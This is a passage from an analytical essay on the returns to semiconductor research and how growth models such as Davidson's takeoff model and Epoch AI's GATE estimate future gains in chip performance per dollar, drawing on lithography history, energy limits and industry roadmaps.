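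Research also takes years to improve chips. The chips of 2008 to 2018 drew partly on work from around 2000, when cumulative research was growing faster than it did later. Allowing for the delay would raise the growth of research behind those chips and lower their r. It would do the same for the earlier period, so the gap between the two periods could widen or narrow. If the delay was longer after 2005 than before, allowing for it would widen the gap, and new manufacturing processes do seem to take longer to develop than they used to.

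Even a correct split of the slowdown between research budgets and falling returns doesn't show which came first. Chip companies base their research budgets largely on sales. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's factbook (SIA 2025), American chip companies have spent more than 15 percent of revenue on R&D for the past 20 years. If slower progress made customers less eager to replace old chips, sales and then research budgets would have grown more slowly. Half the slowdown would still count as the effect of budgets, even though falling returns had started it.

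The most basic doubt is whether the data show any effect of research effort at all. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to various technologies, they often found that no measure of effort explained progress significantly better than leaving effort out. Spending and performance both tend to rise smoothly, so a model in which progress depends only on time can fit about as well. Three readings cannot rule out such a model for chips. It is hard to believe that research had no effect, but an estimate of what ten times as much research would achieve depends more on the equation than on any observed case of research increasing that quickly.

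### Which research and which progress to count

The choice of budgets matters more than any of these problems. Nvidia's R&D spending grew 14 percent a year from 2005 to 2021, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*. Dividing the 28 percent growth in the performance per dollar of GPUs by Nvidia's 14 percent gives an r of 2, which would mean that each doubling takes 41 percent more research than the last. TSMC's R&D grew only 4 to 5 percent a year, so using its budget alone would give an r of about 6.

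Neither company's budget covers all the research behind its chips, because Nvidia relies on TSMC's factories, which rely on ASML's machines, and all three companies use research that universities and materials companies paid for. Erdil and colleagues observe that narrow measures of research effort usually grow faster than broad ones in new fields, because they start from a lower base. Davidson suggests that the narrow measure is more relevant in the short run, while companies are adapting existing manufacturing processes to AI, and that the broad one is more relevant in the long run, when further progress may require new kinds of computer. On that view, an r of 5 would be too optimistic for the next few years if the easiest ways of specialising chips for AI have already been used.

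A smaller complication is that Davidson adjusted spending for consumer prices, whereas the Moore's law study adjusted it for graduates' pay. If engineers' pay rose one percentage point a year faster than prices, the amount of research grew by 4.4 percent a year after 2008 instead of 5.4 percent, and r for 2008–2018 rises from 4.3 to 5.2. Very large increases in spending could drive pay up much faster, because the number of experienced chip engineers can't double in a year.

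The choice of output measure changes the result even more. At the reported wafer prices, the number of transistors per dollar grew about 5 percent a year between 28 nm and 7 nm. Dividing that by the 5.4 percent growth of cumulative research gives an r of about 0.9, so each halving of the cost of a transistor would take slightly more than twice as much research as the one before. That is a collapse in returns, whereas r for the performance per dollar of GPUs declined mildly, from 7.1 to 5.2. Engineers had moved much of their effort from making transistors cheaper to improving performance per dollar, which is the measure a growth model needs. The cost of transistors is a better guide to what would happen if chip designers ran out of ways to get more computing from each transistor.

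Some research only keeps a company where it is. Engineers have to redesign existing circuits for each new process, and Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may do "defensive" research to protect their market position. Such research doesn't affect r as long as it takes up a constant share of the budget, because total and useful research then grow at the same rate. If that share rose from 20 to 50 percent over ten years while total spending grew by 4 percent a year, useful research would fall by about 7 percent over the decade. The measured r would drop sharply, even though improvements would be no harder to find.

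That drop is a real form of diminishing returns if better chips inevitably need more redesign work. It should worry a forecaster less if the added research only takes customers from a competitor, since that research could shrink again if the market changed.

### An estimate for 2023 to 2025

The same division can be done for recent years using Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. That is a continuous rate of 40 percent, with an interval of 31 to 51 percent.

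Research spending is harder to measure, but it can be roughly estimated from sales. Worldwide chip sales rose from $630.5 billion in 2024 to $791.7 billion in 2025, according to SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026). American companies spend at least 15 percent of their revenue on research. If the whole industry spent 15 percent, its research budget was about $119 billion in 2025. Davidson used about $80 billion for 2022, so spending would have grown 14 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent after inflation. The true figure could be lower, since shortages have pushed up chip prices and companies don't usually raise research budgets as fast as sales in a boom.

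The result is not very sensitive to this guess. Suppose cumulative research was still growing by 5.4 percent a year at the start of 2023. One year's spending would then be 5.4 percent of all the research ever done, and even a large increase in spending would take many years to change the growth of the total. The table shows three possibilities.

| Growth of yearly research spending, 2023–2025 | Growth of cumulative research | r | r across Epoch AI's interval |
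|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4% | 7.4 | 5.7–9.4 |
| 10% | 5.8% | 6.9 | 5.3–8.8 |
| 25% | 7.2% | 5.5 | 4.3–7.0 |

At face value, the returns to chip research have recovered to about their pre-2008 level. This is evidence that they haven't kept getting worse since Dennard scaling ended, but only weak evidence that they have improved. Davidson's GPU figure was based on 32-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI's measure also counts gains from circuits built for shorter numbers. Nvidia's pricing probably contributed to the jump in performance per dollar after mid-2024, and three years is a very short period to judge from.

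One-off gains make a larger difference. Without matrix units and faster 4-bit arithmetic, the performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips would have grown about 20 percent a year between 2016 and 2025, or 18 percent as a continuous rate. With cumulative research growing at 5.4 percent, r would be about 3.4, which is lower than Davidson's estimate for 2008–2018, and each doubling would take 23 percent more research than the last. In future, r would be near 7 if designers keep finding gains as large as those, and near 3.4 if they find none.

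Dividing by the growth of yearly spending would be a mistake at the moment. It would give an r of 4 if spending grew by 10 percent a year and 1.6 if it grew by 25 percent, but the difference would arise only because budgets have risen faster than the resulting chips could reach the market. Most designs begun in 2025 will not go on sale until 2027 or 2028, and new manufacturing processes take even longer.

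## Earlier forecasts of the end, and the room that remains

The last premise of the pessimistic argument is that whatever lowered the returns to chip research after 2005 will keep them low. Recent data don't settle whether this is true, because returns in the past few years look healthy only if one counts gains that designers can't repeat. The answer depends largely on whether the cause was an obstacle to one method, a steady rise in difficulty or a ceiling on further gains.

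The table shows how much research each doubling of performance per dollar would take in a hypothetical industry, relative to the first. Difficulty rises by 15 percent per doubling in every column. In the third column, the industry also loses a method at the third doubling, and its research is a third less productive from then on. In the fourth, it faces a ceiling ten doublings above its starting point.

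| Doubling | Steady rise only | Obstacle at the third doubling | Ceiling after the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3rd | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5th | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 8th | 2.7 | 4.0 | 10 |

The performance per dollar of GPUs has doubled about eight times since 2006, and the latest doublings came faster than the earlier ones. A nearby ceiling should have slowed them, unless one-off gains hid it. After five doublings nobody could reliably tell a temporary obstacle from a ceiling, but after eight the difference is obvious. Clock speed does seem to have reached its ceiling over the same years, so whether chips appear to be near a limit depends on what one measures.

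### Optical lithography outlived its forecasts

Experts began predicting the end of optical lithography in 1977. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced why they kept getting it wrong. They started from two formulas:

$$\text{smallest feature} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}, \qquad \text{depth of focus} = k_2 \frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}^2}$$

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture of the lens. Depth of focus is the range of heights within which the wafer's surface must lie for the image to stay sharp. The constant k<sub>1</sub> depends on the lens, the light-sensitive coating and how well the factory controls its process.

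In the late 1970s, engineers took k<sub>1</sub> to be about 1 and k<sub>2</sub> to be 0.5, and they wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. Those values limit the aperture to 0.167. The shortest practical wavelength seemed to be about 240 nm, so the smallest possible feature was 240 / 0.167 = 1,440 nm, or 1.4 micrometres.

The formulas were right, but the inputs changed. Nikon and Canon made better lenses of a different type, and apertures reached 0.5. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus no larger than the feature. Better coatings and process control brought k<sub>1</sub> down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994, experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years.

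The forecasters were wrong again. Resor recalls that a later roadmap had optical lithography ending after the 130 nm node, and that the industry soon dropped that roadmap. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography by 1994. According to SemiWiki, the X-ray effort was based on the false belief that light couldn't print features below 0.25 micrometres. Machines using 193 nm light eventually printed lines about 40 nm wide in a single exposure, 36 times finer than the limit calculated in the 1970s.

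Engineers had spent more than thirty years improving quantities that others had treated as constants, but k<sub>1</sub> can't go below 0.25 for repeated lines printed in one exposure. Those 40 nm lines correspond to a k<sub>1</sub> of 0.28, close to that limit. Factories then had to pay for repeated patterning and later for extreme-ultraviolet machines.

The work also got more expensive. A lithography machine cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s and two to three million by 1994, and an extreme-ultraviolet one costs well over $100 million. Henderson's data on research spending also show that progress cost more as the technology matured. The case is therefore good evidence against the specific limits experts predicted, but it also fits well with a steady rise in difficulty.

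### The dark silicon forecast

In 2011, a team of computer scientists predicted that chips would soon have more transistors than they could use. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, combined three models:

1. The first projected how transistors would improve at each node from 45 nm to 8 nm. It had an optimistic version, from the industry's 2010 roadmap, and a conservative one, from Borkar's predictions.
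2. The second drew on data from real processors to estimate the least power and area that a core needs to reach a given speed.
3. The third calculated how fast a chip with many such cores would run 12 parallel programs.

At each node, the team added cores one at a time within fixed limits of 125 watts and 111 mm², the amounts that four cores used in a 45 nm Intel chip. They stopped when the chip reached either limit, or when doubling the number of cores would have raised speed by less than 10 percent, and they counted any space left over as dark.

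With the optimistic transistors, 21 percent of the chip's area would be dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. The best designs would be on average 7.9 times as fast as the 45 nm chip by 2024, compared with 32 times if performance doubled at every node. With the conservative transistors, they would be 3.7 times as fast by 2018.

Silicon stayed dark both because power was short and because many of the programs ran out of work to divide between cores. Even with a practically unlimited power budget, eight of the 12 programs gained no more than tenfold. By contrast, the team's best 8 nm chip for ray tracing, a graphics task that splits easily into independent parts, had 4,864 cores and only 8 percent dark space.

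AI is more like ray tracing than like most of those 12 programs, so AI chips have been limited by power but mostly not by a shortage of parallel work. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 does 17 times as many ordinary 32-bit operations per second as its K20X of 2012 but uses three times the power, so the gain at equal power is about sixfold. That is between the 3.7-fold and 7.9-fold gains in the forecast, although the comparison is loose because the nodes and tasks differ. When the H100 uses its matrix units, 8-bit numbers and sparsity, its gain over the K20X at equal power is about 340-fold.

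The forecast was therefore roughly right about what ordinary circuits could do within a fixed power budget, but wrong as a guide to AI chips, because their designers changed the circuits and raised the budget. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had written that only radically different designs could close the gap. They doubted that such designs would arrive in time and thought progress might hit a wall within three to five years. Nvidia introduced matrix units six years after the forecast.

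The share of idle silicon is harder to check, because designers fill the spare area with specialised circuits that work only some of the time, partly to make dark silicon useful. For example, a chip running a language model in 4-bit arithmetic has little use for its 64-bit units.

### What a run of failed forecasts proves

Failed predictions of the end are weaker evidence that a technology will keep improving than they seem. Suppose a technology lasts forty years and someone predicts its imminent end every five years. Nearly all of those predictions will fail, and the record will look most encouraging just before the end. Henderson also chose to study optical lithography because its long life was surprising, so it isn't a typical case.

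Optimistic forecasts have a poor record too. The 2010 roadmap projected that clock speeds would rise 3.85-fold by the 8 nm node, which would have taken one 3.06 GHz Intel processor to 11.78 GHz. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues used these figures but considered them much too optimistic. Borkar's conservative figures implied a rise of 34 percent over five nodes, to about 4.1 GHz, which was far closer to what happened. More than twenty years after Intel cancelled its Tejas processor because of heat, clock speeds have not returned to their earlier rate of growth.

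The forecasts differed in what they assumed engineers couldn't change. The lithography forecasts took the lenses and factory practices of the day as fixed. The clock-speed forecast took as fixed the thermal limit on threshold voltage, which no new design of ordinary transistor could remove, and how much cooling customers would pay for.

Leakage rose from about 0.01 percent of switching power at the 1 micrometre node to about 10 percent at 100 nm, and roadmaps from the early 2000s projected that it would dominate by the end of the decade. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that it did not, citing a 2014 finding that less than 2 percent of a processor's energy went to leakage. Fin-shaped transistors helped, but chipmakers had also stopped lowering threshold voltages, and so gave up the voltage reductions that had made Dennard scaling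 work. The forecast's failure is weaker grounds for optimism because it depended partly on that sacrifice.

Henderson mentions iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting, each of which improved sharply when a rival technology appeared but still lost to it. People continued to get better refrigeration, transport and light after the older methods were replaced. For chips, that is reassuring only if a replacement is available when the current methods run out.

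### How far conventional chips are from their energy limit

Ho and colleagues estimated the most arithmetic that a conventional chip could ever do with one joule, the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second. They added up two costs for each 4-bit operation:

$$E = \underbrace{Q \, N}_{\text{switching transistors}} + \underbrace{C \, L \, N \, V^2}_{\text{charging wires}}$$

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch per operation. In the model, each of these transistors has one wire, with length L and capacitance C per unit length. V is the supply voltage.

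The lower bound on Q comes from Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. Storing bits reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. For N, the team started from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each operation, N is 30, but control circuits could raise it to 3,000.

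| Quantity | Today | Range assumed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | at least 10<sup>−16</sup> J for a gate | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> J |
| Wire capacitance per cm | 2 pF | 0.2 to 2 pF |
| Wire length per transistor | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The team repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule, give or take a factor of about five. An H100 does about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> 16-bit operations per joule. Assuming a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, the limit is about 207 times the H100's efficiency, with a range of roughly 40 to 1,000.

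Nvidia's newer GB300 chip does about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on at least 1,100 watts, or at most 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> per joule. The limit is about 350 times higher. For 16-bit arithmetic, the gap is only about 130-fold, because switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers raises the GB300's efficiency sixfold but raises the limit sixteenfold. Closing these gaps would take seven or eight doublings. Energy efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would reach the limit in about 20 years, or 13 to 29 years given the uncertainty in the limit.

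Much of this room depends on lowering voltages, which stopped falling in the 2000s. The middle of the assumed range is about 0.25 V, and lowering the voltage to that level from 0.7 V cuts the energy needed to charge a wire eightfold. Ho and colleagues cite one argument that practical chips need at least 0.5 V. If the voltage were 0.6 V and everything else took its middle value, the efficiency limit would be about 3.6 times lower, or less than 60 times the H100's efficiency. Low voltages also make transistors slow, so a chip near the energy limit might need far more silicon for the same speed and cost more per operation.

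The estimate also understates the energy used to access memory, because it counts only short wires like those inside an arithmetic unit. By Ho and colleagues' figures for current hardware, fetching one 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes as much energy as about 500 operations. Chips that constantly fetch data will fall well short of the limit, however efficient their arithmetic becomes.

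Other assumptions make the limit too strict. It covers only the present kind of chip and excludes analogue computing, memory that does calculations, carbon nanotubes and reversible circuits, which would recover energy instead of losing it as heat.

An energy limit also doesn't directly limit performance per dollar of hardware. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 costing $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If such chips became free but no more efficient, the total cost of computing would fall only elevenfold. If their efficiency also reached the estimated limit, it could fall about 2,300-fold. Energy therefore doesn't hold back performance per dollar today, but it would become the main cost if chips got much cheaper.

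### What the industry plans to build

The most detailed public plan comes from Imec, which works with most of the leading chip companies. Its node names are now in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), so A10 follows the "1.4 nm" node. *The near-term logic technology roadmap* sets out the 2025 version. Under this plan, gate-all-around transistors continue through A10, with the help of an insulating wall that lets neighbouring transistors sit closer together. Manufacturers then switch to the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) from A7.

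Logic circuits use two types of transistor, one that conducts when its gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. The two types now sit side by side, but a CFET stacks one on top of the other, which saves area without making either much smaller. In *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*, imec expects this design to last until at least the A3 node. By then gates will be so short that they lose control of the current unless the silicon beneath them gets thinner too, and very thin silicon conducts poorly. Imec proposes replacing silicon with materials that can form channels only a few atoms thick.

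The 2026 edition of imec's roadmap runs from N2 this year to A2 in about 2041, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that the distance between neighbouring gates will stop shrinking at A10, in 2030. After that, higher density has to come from stacking transistors and arranging them more compactly.

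CFETs exist in laboratories. In late 2025, TSMC presented a test circuit with 101 stages, as EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025) announced. That circuit is far smaller than a chip with billions of transistors, but the plan leaves several years to scale up. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* acknowledges that companies worry about whether the design can be extended to later nodes, which matters because they would have to recover the cost of introducing it.

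Imec also proposes dividing a chip into layers by function, each made with the most suitable process. Stacking whole layers of circuits could continue for longer than shrinking, but it saves less money. A shrink puts more transistors on a wafer for a modest rise in processing cost. Adding a second layer can double the number of transistors, but the layer needs its own processing, which can nearly double the cost. Cooling is also difficult because heat from the lower layers has to escape through the upper ones. Computer architect John Hennessy listed cooling, the density of connections, reliability and yield as the obstacles in a January 2026 talk at Stanford University.

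Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, are less worried about heat than about area. In their model of the next eight nodes, liquid cooling lets a chip with a limited number of layers keep all of its silicon switched on, contrary to the dark silicon forecast. But if designers keep to current approaches, matching past gains as chips move from 3 nm to A1.8 would take at least 78 times as much silicon and cost at least 117 times as much to manufacture.

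The logic transistors in a leading AI chip now cost Nvidia about $650 to $1,100. A 117-fold increase would raise that to $76,000 to $129,000, two to three and a half times what a whole chip sells for today. But if past gains meant doubling performance at each of the eight nodes, the new chip would be 256 times as fast. Performance per dollar of manufacturing cost would then still roughly double over the eight nodes, compared with eight doublings in the past.

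The industry's earlier roadmaps were wrong about clock speeds, wafer sizes and when extreme-ultraviolet lithography would arrive. Imec's roadmap is good evidence that engineers have specific ideas for the next 15 years. It is much weaker evidence of when those ideas will be ready, and it doesn't show that transistors will get cheaper.

### Whether design can make up for slower transistors

Using shorter numbers can't keep making chips faster for much longer. Even if neural networks could work with one-bit numbers, only two halvings remain, from four bits to two and then to one. If each halving doubled a chip's speed, the total gain would be fourfold.

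In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argue more broadly that specialised chips depend on better transistors more than people think. They used datasheets for more than 2,600 processors to estimate how much faster a chip should become from more and better transistors alone. Dividing the actual gain by that estimate gives the part that came from design.

Bitcoin-mining chips improved 510-fold in performance per unit of area in less than four years. Better transistors explain a 307-fold gain, so design contributed a factor of only 1.7. Graphics chips became about 16 times as fast between the 65 nm and 16 nm nodes, and design contributed a factor of at most 1.6. The large gains from specialisation came when miners moved from general-purpose processors to dedicated chips, which they could do only once. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expect designers in each field to eventually find nearly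 all the good ways to arrange its calculations, after which further progress will depend on better transistors.

They then projected how much further each kind of chip could improve by the 5 nm node, which they assumed would be the last.

| Application | Past gain in speed | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | 64× | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| Graphics on GPUs | 16× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
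| Neural networks on reconfigurable chips | 22.5× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
| Bitcoin mining | 600× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

The assumption about 5 nm was wrong, because TSMC has introduced two more full nodes. The forecast for neural networks used only four years of data on reconfigurable chips, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff warned that such a young field was hard to predict.

Nvidia's AI chips nevertheless fit that pattern. After matrix units brought a jump in 2017, performance per transistor rose only threefold in eight years, or 15 percent a year. Peak speed rose 30-fold over those eight years, but a factor of about ten came from using more transistors.

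Hennessy's slides give a physical reason to expect smaller gains from now on. Control circuits took up 30 percent of an Intel processor core but only 2 percent of an early Google AI chip, so designers have little left to remove. Arithmetic circuits already filled 39 percent of the Google chip, so filling the whole chip with them, which is impossible, would have made it at most 2.6 times as fast. He concluded that the easy gains of the first decade of specialised chips were largely gone and that further progress would need new algorithms, models and designs together.

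*Defying Moore* gives a more hopeful view of design. In its simulations, a specialised 12 nm chip beats Nvidia's 5 nm H100 on AI tasks, partly by dropping circuits that GPUs include for other work. If that holds for real chips, better design can still improve performance, even with old transistors. But removing those circuits is also a one-time saving.

The same article explains why language models gain so little from the move from 12 nm to 3 nm. It models a language-model workload in which the chip spends 64 percent of its time on arithmetic, 26 percent on moving data to and from memory and 10 percent on other delays. The move makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged, so the workload runs only 2.9 times as fast. Infinitely fast arithmetic would raise that to about 3.4 times. Larger gains would require moving less data or moving it faster, but memory bandwidth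 per dollar has grown slowly.

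## What growth models assume, and what they should extrapolate

A growth model has to reduce the history of chips to a few numbers. Two well-documented models both base their returns to chip research on Davidson's estimate that GPU performance per dollar doubles 5.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research. Even so, a surge in research spending greatly changes one model's forecast and barely changes the other's.

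### Davidson's takeoff model

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, r starts at 5.2 and falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement in performance per dollar, until it reaches zero at the physical limit. If r were 2 and the limit were a millionfold improvement away, r would drop to 1 after a thousandfold improvement. Davidson reports that this decline hardly affects his results if the limit is at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per dollar, several million times what a dollar of H100 chips performs in two years.

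He expects research spending to speed up once companies and governments recognise how much AI could earn. Inflation-adjusted spending had been growing 4 to 5 percent a year, and he guesses it will grow 17 percent a year. (Growth rates here are continuous unless stated otherwise.) His precedents include US defence research, which grew 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and Nvidia's research budget, which grew 19 percent a year from 2016 to 2021. Multiplying 17 percent by 5.2, he would expect performance per dollar to grow 88 percent a year, doubling about every nine months.

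Reaching that pace would take more than a decade, because r applies to cumulative research, not yearly spending. If growth in yearly spending rose from 5.4 to 17 percent today, cumulative research would be growing 9 percent a year after five years, 12 percent after ten and 16 percent after twenty.

Davidson also used the model to predict that progress in performance per dollar would keep slowing during the 2020s, because cumulative research was growing more slowly each year. With r at 5.2 and cumulative research growing 4 to 5.4 percent a year, performance per dollar should have grown 21 to 28 percent a year. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025 is equivalent to 40 percent a year, though it also counts gains from using numbers with fewer bits. Davidson had warned that the forecast might be too low, because research on AI chips was probably growing faster than chip research as a whole.

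### The starting point and ceiling in GATE

Epoch AI's model, *GATE*, uses the research equation with these default values for hardware:

| Parameter | Default | Range users can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar at the start (FLOP per year per dollar) | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup>–10<sup>19</sup> |
| Ceiling on performance per dollar | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup>–10<sup>25</sup> |
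| Yearly research spending at the start | $100 billion | $10 billion–$1 trillion |
| λ, the response to extra spending | 0.14 | 0.0625–1 |
| φ, the rise in difficulty | 0.0769 | 0.01–1 |

The constant θ makes performance per dollar grow 27.5 percent a year at the start. The default ceiling allows 16.6 doublings, with a range of 10 to 23.

The ceiling comes from the energy limit for conventional chips, about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule. At an electricity price of one cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of what *GATE* assumes for today, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> joules. That is enough for about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> a year over ten years.

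Two steps in this calculation are doubtful. The energy limit is for 4-bit arithmetic, but the starting value is an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. *GATE* also gives a 16-bit limit, 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per joule. Using it would put the ceiling at about 10<sup>22</sup> and remove more than three of the 16.6 doublings.

The electricity price is a stranger input, because cheaper power doesn't increase how many operations a dollar of chips performs. The calculation works only if a chip costs as much as the electricity it uses in ten years. At today's power prices, an H100 costs about five times as much as its electricity over that period. The ceiling therefore combines a physical limit on energy with a guess about how cheap chips will become, and the guess could be wrong in either direction. The wide range allows for this, and *GATE* acknowledges that other bottlenecks could limit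 growth first.

### How 5.2 became 1.8

The usual formula for r, λ / φ, also appears in Epoch AI's documentation. The default values give 0.14 / 0.0769, or about 1.8, yet *GATE* cites Davidson's 5.2 as its evidence.

The discrepancy comes from the order of the steps. *GATE* starts with a λ of 0.4, which describes how progress responds to more researchers. It derives φ from this value and Davidson's estimate:

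$$\phi = \frac{0.4}{5.2} = 0.0769$$

The model then restates λ in terms of spending instead of researchers. It assumes that a 1 percent increase in spending adds only 0.35 percent to research labour, so λ becomes 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. But φ keeps its old value, so the ratio falls from 5.2 to about 1.8.

The conversion wrongly treats 5.2 as a measure of the returns to research labour. Davidson measured research in inflation-adjusted dollars, so his estimate already reflects how much labour and equipment the money bought. To keep r at 5.2 with a λ of 0.14, φ would have to be about 0.027. As it stands, the model can't reproduce the history from which 5.2 was estimated. If research spending grew 5.4 percent a year indefinitely, performance per dollar would eventually grow by only 10 percent a year, whereas GPUs improved by 28 percent.

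The lower figure is partly defensible because a sudden rise in budgets would push up engineers' pay, so each extra dollar would buy less research. That is a good reason to use a low λ for the first years of a surge, but a poor reason to use an r of 1.8 for several decades, since universities could train more engineers in that time.

### Why λ matters as much as r

Correcting r would change *GATE*'s forecasts little over ten years, because λ controls how quickly progress responds to spending. The next table keeps r at 5.2, raises the growth of yearly spending from 5.4 to 17 percent for ten years, and ignores the ceiling.

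| λ | Gain in performance per dollar after ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in Davidson's main estimate) | 99× |
| 0.4 | 33× |
| 0.14 | 21× |
| Any value, if spending growth stays at 5.4% | 17× |

With its own defaults, and again without the ceiling, *GATE* gives a 16-fold gain if spending grows 17 percent a year and a 12-fold gain if spending stays flat. Yearly spending ends up 5.5 times as high in the first scenario as in the second, so hardware progress during the model's first decade depends mostly on time.

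We can't tell from the historical record which λ is right. When spending grows at a steady rate, the pace of progress depends on λ and φ only through their ratio. Estimating them separately would require a sharp change in spending, and chip research has never had one as large as the surges that growth models simulate. *GATE* takes its λ of 0.4 from research on Stockfish, a chess program, because those data were by far the best available. Improving a chess program requires no factories, so λ could easily be different for chips.

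Epoch AI says that its model's outputs are conditional on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the qualitative results. This caution applies to chips too.

### Returns to researchers alone

If AI replaces chip researchers, the research workforce could grow much faster than the laboratories, test equipment and trial production lines that researchers use. A model of this feedback should therefore use the returns to thinking alone. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimated these returns in a note they describe as rough. They rounded the returns to all inputs to 5 and assumed that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs. Doubling the number of researchers without adding equipment then gives r = 0.6 × 5 = 3.

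They doubled the 3 to 6 because better chips let companies train more capable AI systems and run more of them. They then lowered the 6 to about 4, since returns should fall as researchers use up the easier improvements. Only the 3 describes performance per dollar, and the same one-third reduction would lower it to about 2. That is close to the 1.8 in *GATE*, but for a different reason.

The feedback loop between chips and AI research speeds up if r is above 1. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of this happening without help from better software at very roughly 65 percent, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. The loop could therefore accelerate even if their estimate of r is far off. But the 60 percent share is an assumption, and the calculation holds only if extra thinking can make up for missing equipment.

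Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current kind of chip, and about a millionfold if it approached the limit set by Landauer's principle. *GATE* allows a 100,000-fold improvement within the current kind, though both draw on the same study of energy limits. A hundredfold is roughly the remaining gain in energy efficiency for 16-bit arithmetic. *GATE*'s figure is higher mostly because it also includes a switch to 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that the prices of power and chips will fall.

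### The same surge under five values of r

The next table compares five values of r, with λ set to 1. The second and third columns assume that cumulative research grows 17 percent a year from the start. The last two assume that yearly spending starts growing 17 percent a year, while growth in cumulative research starts at 5.4 percent and takes time to catch up.

| r | Doubling time | Ten-year gain | Ten-year gain with the delay | With the delay and a ceiling 100,000 times today's level |
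|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 7 months | 175,000× | 530× | 130× |
| 5.2 | 9 months | 6,900× | 99× | 44× |
| 4.3 | 11 months | 1,500× | 45× | 25× |
| 1.8 | 27 months | 21× | 4.9× | 4.4× |
| 1 | 49 months | 5.5× | 2.4× | 2.3× |

The final column uses Davidson's rule, under which r falls steadily and reaches zero at the ceiling. The row for r = 1.8 is well below the forecast in *GATE* because progress in this table starts at r times 5.4 percent, or about 10 percent a year, rather than 27.5 percent.

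Applying the gains from a growing research budget immediately, without the delay, causes a much larger error than estimating r from the wrong decade. At an r of 5.2, the delay reduces the ten-year gain about 70-fold, while lowering r from 5.2 to 4.3 reduces the delayed gain by a little more than half. With an r of 7.1 and no delay, performance per dollar would pass the default ceiling of *GATE* within the ten years.

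The ceiling hardly affects the lower rows, because progress in those rows never gets near it. Physical limits therefore matter little to a ten-year forecast unless it is optimistic about returns.

### Four ways to extrapolate

The best argument for using the long-run r is that obstacles are normal. Chipmakers ran into a power limit with nMOS circuits in the early 1980s and repeatedly had to replace their lithography methods. A long average includes both setbacks and recoveries, whereas a short one may consist mostly of one or the other. This argument supports Davidson's figure of 6.7 for 1970 to 2018 rather than his 7.1, which leaves out most of the difficult years. But some of the early gains came from lowering voltages and letting chips use more power, and neither can happen again on that scale. Using a long average therefore means assuming that equally large gains will keep occurring.

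A forecaster who gives more weight to that objection will prefer the post-2008 value of 4.3, or 5.2 for GPUs. These values reflect the conditions in which engineers now work, with voltages nearly fixed and wafers getting more expensive. But recent estimates range from 3.4 to about 7, depending on the years and one-off gains included, so it makes more sense to run a model across that range than to treat 5.2 as a measurement.

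Physical limits mean that r must eventually fall to zero, but they don't require a steady decline, and a steady decline fits the past badly. If r is 5.2 today and reaches zero after five more tenfold improvements in performance per dollar, it falls by about 1 with each. Performance per dollar improved by about ten orders of magnitude between 1970 and 2008, so at that rate r would have been about 17 in 1970 and 7 in 2008, with an average of about 12. Davidson's data give 7.1 for the period. Returns may have been falling since 2008 as chips approach a ceiling, but they can't have been falling at that rate since 1970. A modeller could reasonably keep r constant for several more doublings before lowering it, and should test whether the results depend on when the decline starts.

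The fourth approach gives transistor density, chip design and profit margins separate terms:

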